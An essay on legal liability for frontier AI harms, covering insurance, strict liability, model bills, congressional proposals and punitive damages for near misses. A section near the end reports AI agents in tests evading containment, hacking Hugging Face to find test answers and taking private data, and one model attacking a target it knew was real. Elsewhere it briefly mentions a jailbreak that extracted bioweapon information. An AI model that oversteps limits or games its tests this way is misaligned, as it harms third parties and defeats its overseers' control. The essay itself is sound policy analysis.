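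Insurers also struggled to tell careful customers from careless ones. They relied on long questionnaires, from which they might learn that a company used encryption but not whether it had set it up properly. An insurer that inspected companies more thoroughly risked losing customers to a competitor. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, and a company that improved its security might save nothing. Insurers even supplied some of the lawyers who tried to keep investigators' findings out of court.

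Schwarcz and Wolff expect similar problems with AI agents and catastrophic misuse, but they think insurers could manage risks that cause many visible accidents, such as driverless car crashes. They prefer laws like California's SB 53, which requires large developers to report incidents and safeguards, because regulators and insurers could learn from the reports.

In his reply, Trout accepts much of the history but argues that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to demand protections such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* also credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. An insurer can also attack a live AI model to see how it fails, which is much cheaper than stress-testing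 a nuclear plant.

Trout's best evidence that insurers can price rare disasters comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be roughly right. Frontier AI, like nuclear power, has few companies for an insurer to inspect, but it changes much faster. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete is doubling about every four months, so even good data on past losses would soon be outdated. In addition, most of the people who understand the newest models work for the developers.

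Trout's fallback argument is that even crude premiums would help. A developer whose premium rose with its revenue or number of users would have a reason to expand more slowly, even if the insurer could not judge its safeguards. Slower expansion would reduce risk from products already on the market, but these premiums would not reward a developer for making them safer. They would also miss much of the danger from models that a developer uses only internally. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running inside OpenAI, and a premium based on sales would have been the same if OpenAI had never run them. To price that risk, an insurer would need access to unreleased models and staff who could test them.

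## Should catastrophic harm carry strict liability?

There is a good economic case for making developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, but American courts probably won't do it unless a legislature tells them to. They could do it under an existing rule that makes people who carry on abnormally dangerous activities pay for the harm they cause, however careful they were.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

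In 1860, water from mill owner John Rylands's new reservoir in Lancashire broke through disused shafts and flooded a neighbor's coal mine. Rylands had hired competent contractors and had not been careless himself. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), the House of Lords held him liable anyway, because he had brought onto his land something likely to do damage if it escaped.

American courts developed a similar rule for activities such as blasting and storing explosives. Under the American Law Institute's 1977 Restatement, a judge considers how likely the activity is to cause harm, how serious the harm would be, and whether reasonable care could remove the risk. The judge also considers how common the activity is, whether it suits its location, and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger. The 2010 Restatement requires only that the activity create a foreseeable and highly significant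 risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. The second condition excludes driving, even though it kills tens of thousands of Americans a year.

The condition about reasonable care often decides the case. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a tank car leaked acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic chemical, in a rail yard near Chicago, forcing nearby residents to leave their homes and costing the railroad about $981,000 in cleanup. The railroad argued that shipping the chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous. Judge Richard Posner disagreed because carelessness had caused the leak, and he thought negligence law could deter such leaks well enough. He thought strict liability was more useful for risks that remain despite reasonable care, when the best response may be to move the activity or do less of it.

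### Does frontier AI qualify?

The Future of Life Institute compares frontier AI development to blasting and handling toxic chemicals, because it considers the risk high even with safeguards in place. This view has some expert support. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that witnesses at a Senate hearing on September 30, 2026, mostly agreed that frontier systems would advance beyond their developers' ability to control them. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the danger that AI agents pose to outsiders. No AI catastrophe has occurred so far, but the risk of an unlikely harm can still be highly significant if the harm would be enormous.

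A developer could reply that the problems seen so far were avoidable. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had reduced its models' safeguards before they broke into Hugging Face, and that Anthropic had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet before its models intruded on three organizations. If ordinary care would have prevented these intrusions, Posner's reasoning supports a negligence rule.

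Common usage is also open to argument. The 2010 Restatement treats electricity transmission as common usage, though only a few companies do it, because power lines reach nearly everyone. Developers could likewise argue that although only a few companies train frontier models, chatbots reach nearly everyone. In states that still use the 1977 list, they could also cite AI's benefits, which is close to Ryan Calo's reason for doubting that courts will impose strict liability.

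A court could apply strict liability to some uses of AI and not others because, as Posner noted, the rule applies to activities, not substances. Answering customers' questions and running a thousand unsupervised hacking agents are different activities, even if both use the same model. Running the agents looks much more like blasting, a standard example of an activity that carries strict liability.

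Deliberate misuse makes the comparison harder. In *Martin v. Harrington & Richardson* (1984), a federal appeals court refused to treat selling handguns as ultrahazardous, because the danger came from how people used them. A developer whose customer made a weapon could cite that case. But in *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft, damaging buildings two miles away. Alaska's highest court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable despite the crime. A developer whose model weights were stolen might therefore be in a worse legal position than one that sold access to a terrorist.

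The institute also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when the developer holds the evidence. Washington's highest court accepted a similar argument in *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a 17-year-old died when gasoline from a runaway trailer caught fire around her car. The court imposed strict liability partly because such fires destroy the evidence of what went wrong. But an AI developer's records would usually survive, and a court could order the developer to produce many of them. Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining a system's inner workings, as when a driverless car runs a red light. After an engineered epidemic, victims might find it harder to establish which model the attacker had used, if any. Strict liability would not solve that problem, because they would still have to prove causation.

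### More care, or less activity

Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care owes nothing for the harm that remains, so it has no financial reason to limit how much of a risky activity it does. Steven Shavell explained this problem in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a developer is deciding how many groups of AI agents to run on its own research, and each group creates $20 million of expected harm to outsiders even with every reasonable precaution. The developer would owe nothing for that harm, however many groups it ran.

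| Agents | Developer's profit before liability | Expected harm to outsiders | Society's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | $50 million | $20 million | $30 million gain |
| Second group | $30 million | $20 million | $10 million gain |
| Third group | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million loss |

Under negligence, the developer runs all three groups, and society gains $30 million. Under strict liability, it runs only two, and society gains $40 million. A court could in theory hold that running the third group was negligent, but judges usually ask how carefully a company did something, not whether it should have done less.

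Strict liability also gives developers a financial reason to invent better safeguards. Suppose the standard precautions leave $100 million of expected harm in the coming year, and a $40 million research project has a 50% chance of finding a way to remove it in time. The project would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so a strictly liable developer would fund it and expect to gain $10 million. Under a negligence rule, a developer that already took the standard precautions would save nothing by funding the project, and if it succeeded, courts might start expecting the developer to use the new method.

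Negligence law can require more care than an industry usually takes. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey. Radio forecasts would have warned the crews, but the tugs had no working radios. Judge Learned Hand held that the tugs were unseaworthy without them, even though most tug companies did not supply them. Radios were already on sale, however, and a court would find it much harder to blame an AI developer for failing to use a safeguard that nobody had invented.

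Ramakrishnan worries that developers have an incentive to stay ignorant of faults. Strict liability might also weaken that incentive, because a developer would have to pay whether or not it knew about a fault, and so would have more to gain from finding and fixing it. It might still avoid keeping written records if a court could use them to justify punitive damages.

Strict liability does not remove the limit on what a company can pay, so a developer worth far less than $1 trillion would still spend too little on research that could prevent a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

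### Two standards side by side

The Future of Life Institute's two model bills of July 2026 would set different standards for ordinary and catastrophic harm. Both cover general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and powerful enough to cause serious harm. The product liability bill would make these models products under a state's existing law. Courts would consider a model's human control mechanisms, its safety and security protocols, and how rigorously the developer had tested it before release when deciding whether it was defective. The catastrophe bill would add strict liability for harms above its threshold.

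| | Product liability bill | Catastrophe bill |
|---|---|---|
| What the victim must prove | A defect that caused the harm | That the model caused catastrophic harm |
| Who can be liable | Developers, distributors and deployers | Frontier developers only |
| Defenses | The developer is not the manufacturer if someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered the model | Reasonable care is no defense |
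| Open-weight models | The same rule about alterations | For five years after release, liability for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered copies |
| Enforcement | Ordinary state product liability suits | Private suits, including class actions, within six years of discovering the injury; attorney general suits for civil penalties |

Neither bill would let a developer defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own. If several frontier developers contributed to a catastrophe, they would be jointly and severally liable and would divide the cost according to how much each contributed.

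Suppose a customer uses the tutoring company's chemistry chatbot to make a nerve agent and kills 150 people. Under the catastrophe bill, the model's developer would have to pay no matter how careful it had been. The tutoring company would be exempt from the new strict liability, but victims could still sue it for negligence because the bill leaves existing claims in place. If the attack killed 90 people and injured few others, the victims would have to prove negligence or a defect. A careful developer might then owe nothing, even though its precautions and the risk it ran were the same as in the first case.

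This differs from the traditional rule, under which the danger of the activity matters more than the size of the accident. A company that blasts rock is strictly liable even for one broken window. The institute would treat frontier AI development as ultrahazardous only when it causes a catastrophe, which keeps everyday injuries under ordinary law but makes the standard depend partly on luck. LawAI, a legal research organization, has instead recommended making developers and some deployers strictly liable for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harm from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. On its face, that rule would apply even if a nerve agent killed only one person. It would be easier to justify as a deterrent, because the developer can't know in advance how many people an attacker will kill.

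The computing threshold is a weakness in both bills. Neither would cover a developer that trained an equally dangerous model with less computing power, or a company whose companion chatbot ran on a smaller model, even if the chatbot harmed many teenagers. New Jersey's A5607, by contrast, would apply to chatbots regardless of the computing power used to train them.

The open-weight rule is stricter in that it holds a developer liable for altered copies it can neither monitor nor withdraw, but more lenient in that the catastrophe must have been reasonably foreseeable. A developer that kept its weights private would be liable for all catastrophic harm that its model caused. Five years of potential liability could still persuade American developers to stop releasing powerful models openly. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, states that more than 70 companies, including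 Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban open-weight models, arguing that such models strengthen defenses and increase transparency. It also describes how Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about subjects including biological weapons. An American court could order Moonshot to compensate victims of a resulting attack, but they might have trouble collecting the money.

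### Two proposals in Congress

Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which concerns harm by AI agents, on October 7, 2026. The bill would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Wu describes it as a way to make it easier for third parties to sue, so it would help the people whom contracts and customer pressure protect least. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks the same day, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

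The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on October 1, would keep a fault standard and apply only to hacking. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. According to 葉, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and had not put reasonable safeguards in place. The agent's operator would be liable if it knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage. The US Attorney General and state attorneys general could bring cases.

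A developer that spent heavily on containment but still lost control of an agent could be liable under the CLAIM Act but not under the Hawley-Murphy bill. The Hawley-Murphy bill would also give the developer less reason to invent new safeguards, since it could avoid liability by using reasonable ones. Courts would have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a model that legitimate security teams buy because it can find weaknesses in their systems.

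The Hawley-Murphy bill has one advantage for very large harms. Murphy said that executives could go to prison, and a company's bankruptcy would not protect them from that. The threat of prison could therefore deter executives even after their company had reached the limit of what it could pay. But criminal punishment for what someone "should have known" is harsh, and it could lead engineers and executives to avoid legitimate security research.

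### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration says it prefers liability to new safety rules. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to Stanciuc. David Sacks, the White House's former lead official on AI, also argues that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that President Trump has said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand, and that on October 9 his AI task force warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. The task force did not say what would happen to companies that don't comply.

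Taken literally, Bessent's words are closer to strict liability than to current law, which usually requires a victim to prove carelessness or a defect. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland it was unsettled whether AI companies have a legal responsibility to secure their models against contributing to harm. Gabriel Weil warned that an AI agent could do something that would be a crime if a human did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

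Cohen and colleagues think companies may have more legal exposure than this suggests, and hacking is the clearest example. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could meet this standard by turning off a capable model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks. An executive order that Trump signed in June told the Attorney General to prioritize hacking cases involving AI. The lawyers advise companies to document their decisions about safeguards, because a written risk assessment could help defend them against a charge of recklessness.

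The provision still requires intentional access. Cohen and colleagues cite *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet. Morris had meant the program to enter other people's computers, though not to crash them. In their other example, a court let a driver sue Porsche over a software update that had allegedly damaged his car. Porsche had sent the update deliberately. A developer that wanted its agents to stay inside a sealed test environment could argue that both cases differ from its own.

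Paul Ohm told senators that existing law, including state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices, could provide a basis for civil cases, and he praised the common law as "flexible and adaptable", according to Roll Call. He still wanted new legislation. LaCasse reports that he suggested letting people sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Ohm would reserve strict liability for serious physical injury or death connected to an AI cyber incident. A business that lost only data or revenue could sue, but it might have to prove fault. Because his boundary depends on the kind of injury, a single death in a hospital could trigger strict liability.

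### Lawsuits or regulators

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung saw a supporting role for tort law, which they thought could fill gaps until regulators took over. But they thought that it works poorly for harms too large to compensate, that courts may adapt too slowly, and that overconfident developers may go ahead despite the risk of liability. They also worried that strict liability might hold back innovation.

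Weil replied that liability should be the centerpiece, because developers currently leave other people to bear much of the risk they create. Governments cannot easily tax that risk as they can tax carbon emissions. A ton of carbon does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can say how much danger a particular training decision adds. If an AI system hurts someone, however, a court can often trace the harm to a particular company. Regulators would also know less than developers when setting safety rules, and could only require precautions that somebody had already thought of.

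Weil would have legislatures set the rules in advance because courts are slow. He would also make developers buy insurance before deployment, so that an overconfident developer would need a more cautious insurer to accept the risk too. He would address harms too large for any company to pay for by allowing punitive damages in smaller cases. His approach is convincing for catastrophes only if those damages work well.

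Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) provides criteria for comparing the two positions. Liability works better when companies know much more than regulators about their own risks, and when the state can save money by acting only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies could not pay for the harm or might avoid being sued. Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, which supports Weil. But they could not pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which supports van der Merwe and his coauthors. Weil's case is stronger for smaller harms, because developers can pay for them and victims can usually identify the developer responsible.

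Weil accepts that lawsuits cannot deal with everything, so his position is compatible with a good deal of regulation. A developer might be unable to keep a foreign government's hackers out, and for that he would consider security rules and direct government help. Liability also misses indirect effects. In his example, Meta releases an open-weight model, Chinese developers learn from it and catch up, and OpenAI then rushes out an unsafe system to stay ahead. No court would make Meta pay for the resulting harm.

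### The innovation objection and the case for general law

Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee stressed the need to stay ahead of China, and Senator Joni Ernst said "we must continue to innovate". The economic version of this objection is that developers would bear the full cost of their mistakes but receive only part of the benefit of their work. In the example of the research agents, running the third group causes society a net loss of $10 million. If the group also produced medical discoveries worth $25 million to patients who never paid the developer, society would instead gain $15 million. Under strict liability, the developer still wouldn't run it, because it would expect $20 million in claims and earn only $10 million.

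Weil would pay for the discoveries directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. A $15 million prize would make the third group profitable again while leaving the developer responsible for the harm. Such payments are better targeted than letting every developer avoid liability, including those whose products bring outsiders few benefits. But the government would have to recognize valuable discoveries and fund them, and a legislature might pass the liability rule without funding the prizes.

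Dickinson objects to new legislation more generally. He argues that new technologies, such as printing presses, comic books and elevators, repeatedly provoke wonder, then fear, then badly designed laws. In his view, legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, large companies are well placed to shape rules in their own favor, and agencies then find the rules difficult to update. He would rely mostly on tort, contract and criminal law, with changes that are "rare, modest, and general". He also cites work by Lior on private insurance as an alternative to regulation in some contexts.

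His argument is a stronger objection to the Future of Life Institute's catastrophe bill than to strict liability itself. The bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations is a technical detail that can quickly become outdated. The rule on abnormally dangerous activities is much older than computers, and a court could apply it to a frontier developer without a new statute. The concern about large companies shaping the rules is less persuasive here, because the bill would put its new liability on those companies and exempt startups that build on their models.

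Insurance is not a complete alternative either, because it depends on liability. A court can decide whether frontier AI is abnormally dangerous only when somebody brings a suitable case, which for a catastrophe could be after people have died. A developer that expects to win such a case has no reason to pay for better safeguards now, whereas a statute could establish in advance that it would have to pay for the harm.

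## Can punitive damages for near misses deter catastrophes?

Punitive damages for near misses could deter catastrophes in theory, but the Supreme Court's limits on such awards would block most of the money needed to make them a deterrent. A developer that caused a trillion-dollar catastrophe would go bankrupt long before paying for all the damage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes to "pull forward" that liability into smaller cases. When a system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident shows that a much larger harm was possible, the court would add punitive damages equal to the expected cost of the catastrophe the developer risked.

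### How the award works

In Weil's example, an AI system deceives people into joining a drug trial. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages total $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe averaging $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

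The $2 billion includes only harms too large for anyone to pay for. In the AXRP interview, Weil suggested starting with a low threshold for such harms and estimated that the largest current insurance policies were about $10 billion. If a developer showed that it could insure itself for $100 billion, the threshold would rise to that amount, because ordinary damages could then cover anything smaller.

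Awards like this would change the incentives of the developer that refused to spend $50 million on protecting its model weights. The protection would avert only $5 million of ordinary claims, but also $500 million of expected catastrophic harm. If punitive damages made the developer pay for both, the protection would leave it $455 million better off, which equals the net gain to society.

Weil's rule joins routine and catastrophic harm more closely than any other proposal. The Future of Life Institute proposes a separate rule for catastrophes, which victims could use only after one had happened. Under Weil's rule, the developer would pay a hundred sick people damages for a catastrophe that never occurred. Lawyers would have a strong reason to take their case, because a one-third fee would be about $670 million, compared with $3.3 million if the court awarded only compensation.

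The drawback is that a few people would receive enormous sums for reasons that have little to do with their injuries. Someone who suffered the same $100,000 harm from a system that posed no wider danger would get only $100,000. Paying out the $2 billion would also leave the developer with less money to compensate victims if it later caused a real catastrophe.

### Weighting the award

Developers will try hardest to prevent whatever injuries bring the largest awards, so Weil wants those awards to go to cases where preventing the injury would also reduce the larger risk. His formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, is:

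punitive damages for one plaintiff = N × (C₁ ÷ C) × (E₁ ÷ E)

N is the expected harm that would be too large to pay for. C₁ is the plaintiff's own compensation, and C is the total payable harm expected from the developer's conduct. Elasticity is how strongly a kind of harm is linked to the catastrophic risk. E₁ is the elasticity for the plaintiff's kind of injury, and E is the average across all the payable harm.

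Suppose the drug trial system causes another $30 million of harm by miscalculating doses, and correcting its arithmetic would do little to reduce its tendency to deceive people. The average elasticity, weighted by the size of each harm, is then 0.4.

| Fault | Compensation | Elasticity | Punitive damages without weighting | Punitive damages with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving volunteers | $10 million | 1 | $500 million | $1.25 billion |
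| Miscalculating doses | $30 million | 0.2 | $1.5 billion | $750 million |

With weighting, the developer pays $125 in punitive damages for each dollar of harm from deception and $25 for each dollar of harm from a wrong dose. If juries applied the formula accurately, correcting the arithmetic would save the developer $30 million in compensation but none of the $2 billion in punitive damages, because all of it would then go to the deceived volunteers.

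### Paying for the times nobody sues

Weil's proposal rests on an older economic argument. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Polinsky and Shavell argued that courts should multiply damages to make up for the times a wrongdoer escapes liability. If a company causes $100,000 of harm and victims can hold it liable only one time in four, it should pay $400,000 when they do, of which $300,000 is punitive. By this reasoning, malice is mostly irrelevant to deterring companies. Polinsky and Shavell saw no deterrence case for punishing Exxon over the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska, because the spill was sure to be noticed and traced to Exxon.

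Weil's developer escapes liability because it cannot pay, even if victims can find it. But the same arithmetic applies to his example, which doesn't account for the chance that no lawsuit occurs. If deploying the drug trial system had only a 10% chance of leading to a lawsuit of this kind, the developer would treat a $2 billion award as an expected cost of $200 million, a tenth of the true figure. The court would have to award $20 billion to raise the expected cost to $2 billion.

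Weil's formula gives $20 billion if C is the payable harm that the developer should have expected in advance. But he also writes that estimating C means working out how much harm the system has actually done, which gives $2 billion. The difference matters because many developers could pay $2 billion but not $20 billion.

### What the Constitution allows

The punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim against a customer, exposing him to a verdict far above his coverage. A Utah jury awarded him and his wife $145 million in punitive damages, which was 145 times their compensation after the trial judge reduced it to $1 million. The US Supreme Court threw out the punitive award, holding that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment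 by the courts. At nine to one, the drug trial participants would share $90 million, or 4.5% of the risk that Weil wants the developer to pay for.

Weil points out that some precedents support higher ratios of punitive to compensatory damages. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld a $10 million punitive award in a dispute over oil and gas rights where the actual loss was $19,000. The lead opinion considered how much harm the defendant's scheme could have done if it had worked. It repeated a West Virginia court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and accepted that a jury could punish this near miss with damages far above the price of the glasses. Ten years later, in *Mathias v. Accor*, Judge Posner upheld punitive awards of $186,000 each to two hotel guests who had each been awarded $5,000 in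 compensation for bedbug bites. He reasoned partly that a company that often avoids getting caught should pay more when it is caught.

*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is a bigger obstacle than the ratio. An Oregon jury awarded a smoker's widow $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jurors to think about all the other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a company for injuring people outside the case. It added that the potential harm courts had considered in the past was harm the defendant might have done to the plaintiff.

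Nearly all of Weil's $2 billion is potential harm to people other than the hundred participants. If the expected harm is spread evenly across 330 million Americans, it comes to about $6 each, or about $600 for the participants together. A jury may treat danger to the public as evidence of how badly a company behaved, but Weil's formula charges the company for that danger directly.

A plaintiff could try to distinguish the tobacco case. The Court worried that Philip Morris could not defend itself against absent smokers, for example by showing that one of them had known the dangers. An AI developer could contest the size of a catastrophic risk in court, because the risk came from the same decision that injured the plaintiff. The argument is fair, but a lower court would have to explain why the Supreme Court's statements about potential harm do not rule it out.

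### What a legislature could change

Most states also require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could rarely prove in AI cases. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, plaintiffs must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence. A company there usually owes punitive damages for an employee's conduct only if a senior manager took part in it, approved it or knowingly kept a dangerous employee on. Virginia caps punitive damages at $350,000, and Nebraska does not allow them.

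Legislatures can change all of these rules, and Weil argues that state courts could drop the malice requirement themselves. A state could also take part of each award to limit the plaintiff's windfall. Georgia already takes 75% of punitive damages in product liability cases, after deducting a share of the legal costs. A drug trial participant who kept a quarter of a $20 million award would still receive $5 million, which is a strong reason to sue.

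Neither a state nor Congress can repeal the constitutional limits, but either might be able to avoid some of them by turning the award into a civil penalty for creating catastrophic risk. Courts give legislatures more freedom over penalties that a statute sets in advance. In *St. Louis, Iron Mountain & Southern Railway v. Williams* (1919), the Supreme Court upheld a $75 penalty for overcharging a passenger 66 cents, a ratio of more than 100 to 1. A penalty paid to the government must not be grossly disproportionate to the offense, but a court would judge that by the seriousness of the developer's conduct and not only by one victim's medical bills.

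Weil's plan relies on private plaintiffs, and a penalty could keep them involved. Under the federal False Claims Act, people who sue companies for defrauding the government usually keep 15% to 30% of what they recover. A similar rule could let an injured person, or an engineer who saw the near miss, bring the case. Nobody has tested whether the courts would accept multibillion-dollar penalties for a catastrophe that did not happen.

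### The break-ins of 2026

The intrusions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents come closer to Weil's idea of a near miss than anything else so far. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents it was testing for hacking ability in July 2026 got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to their test and obtained a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model with reduced safeguards did most of this, and some agents declined to take part.

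A team at OpenAI had noticed agents gaining forbidden internet access in late May. But the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how much the agents were communicating with one another. OpenAI later found that its current monitoring system would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three models had entered the systems of three organizations. Anthropic had incorrectly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. One model continued after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest one stopped. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's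 data.

The main victims were organizations that had to investigate and repair the damage. Hugging Face used an open-weight model to go through more than 17,000 of the agents' actions, according to TechSpot. Individuals may also have lost some privacy. California alleges that OpenAI's agents reached employee records at other organizations, including names, birth dates and addresses (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

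Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff, but its chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said he isn't suing. He instead asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Weil's plan needs a victim who is willing to sue, but a company like Hugging Face may prefer to negotiate, and may have other reasons to stay on good terms with a large AI developer.

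The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in September over its agents' breach of Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had not sued. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the nonprofit's claimed injury is the dozens of hours its staff spent briefing people about the incident, and that it wants court orders, not damages. Lotz's *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that its founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would lead the whole industry to change how it develops models.

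California sued OpenAI on November 16 for public nuisance and unfair competition. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of unfair gains and penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The total could be far higher if the court counted each user OpenAI allegedly misled as a separate violation.

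### What a jury would have to estimate

Suppose Hugging Face did sue and proved that it had spent $5 million on repairs. California's computer crime law lets the owner of a hacked system recover such costs, so the claim could succeed even though courts are reluctant to compensate economic loss in negligence cases. The law also allows punitive damages for willful violations, but Hugging Face would have to prove malice, oppression or fraud. California alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without proper oversight. OpenAI could answer that the managers responsible did not understand what the agents were doing.

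Under Weil's rule the jury would then have to put a dollar value on the harm that might have happened. He suggests that expert evaluators estimate, for each route to catastrophe, the chance that the model was capable of it, the chance that a capable model would do it, and the resulting harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has raised the possibility of agents hacking the power grid, according to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026). If there was a 20% chance that the model could cause a $100 billion blackout and a 0.5% chance that it would do so if it could, that route would add $100 million to the award. With 5% in place of 0.5%, it would add $1 billion.

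The jury would have to judge the risk as it would have looked to a reasonable person with OpenAI's information when the company ran the tests. The break-in could help experts decide which routes to examine, but Weil says they should not raise the probabilities merely because it happened. Jurors who had just spent weeks hearing about the break-in would find it hard to keep it from raising their own estimates.

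OpenAI's account of the incident could support both sides. The company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that its models' capabilities made a loss of control possible. But it also described agents with a narrow goal, most of which already had the answer they were looking for.

Elasticity would be just as contentious. Anthropic regards its incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It could argue that closing an internet connection would have prevented them without making the models less dangerous, so the elasticity was low. A plaintiff could respond that reliable isolation would also contain a more dangerous model, and that one of Anthropic's models kept attacking a target it had identified as real.

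### Catastrophes that give no warning

Weil concedes that his approach fails if accidents that developers can pay for rarely precede catastrophes. Suppose only one in a thousand deployments like that of the drug trial system led to a lawsuit before anything worse happened. The court would then have to award $2 trillion to make the developer expect a cost of $2 billion. No developer could pay that, so it would again ignore most of the risk.

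The 2026 incidents offer some support for Weil's view that dangerous agents will cause smaller harm first. They provide much less evidence about people who misuse a model. Weil accepts that other policies may be necessary where no warning is likely.

### Unreliable probabilities

The obvious objection to the $2 billion award is that nobody knows whether the risk was 0.2%, 2% or almost nothing. Extremely small probabilities can also dominate the award. In the AXRP interview, Weil imagined a system that carried a 0.01% risk of killing a million people and a 0.0001% risk of wiping out humanity. If each life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the expected harm is $1 billion from the first risk and $80 billion from the second. An expert who thought extinction ten times less likely would cut the award by $72 billion, and no experiment could settle whose estimate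 was right.

Weil replies that every policy on catastrophic risk depends on an estimate like this, even if nobody states it. A regulator who requires a $50 million safeguard has implicitly decided that the risk justifies the cost. A jury has an advantage over the regulator because it sees how a particular system failed. Jurors already put figures on pain and suffering with the help of opposing experts. In Weil's view, their estimates do not have to be precise as long as the errors are not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect on average.

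The first part of this reply is right, but the part about averages is weaker. Suppose the true figure is $2 billion and juries are equally likely to award $200 million or $3.8 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer worth $2 billion can lose no more than that, so it expects to pay $1.1 billion. Judges who reduced the highest awards to a single-digit ratio of punitive to compensatory damages would lower the average payment further.

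Evidence also suggests that juries are poor at turning their views into dollars. For *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998), Daniel Kahneman, David Schkade and Cass Sunstein gave descriptions of injury cases to people eligible for jury service. The participants largely agreed on how outrageous each company's behavior was, but their dollar awards varied enormously. Weil's formula would at least give jurors a method, though they would still have to choose the inputs.

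### A motive to hide near misses

If the developer in the drug trial example could keep the deception secret, it would avoid $10 million in liability under ordinary law and $2.01 billion under Weil's rule. The two organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions until it told them. Anthropic came forward when it faced no award of this size, but a company that expected one might never begin such a review.

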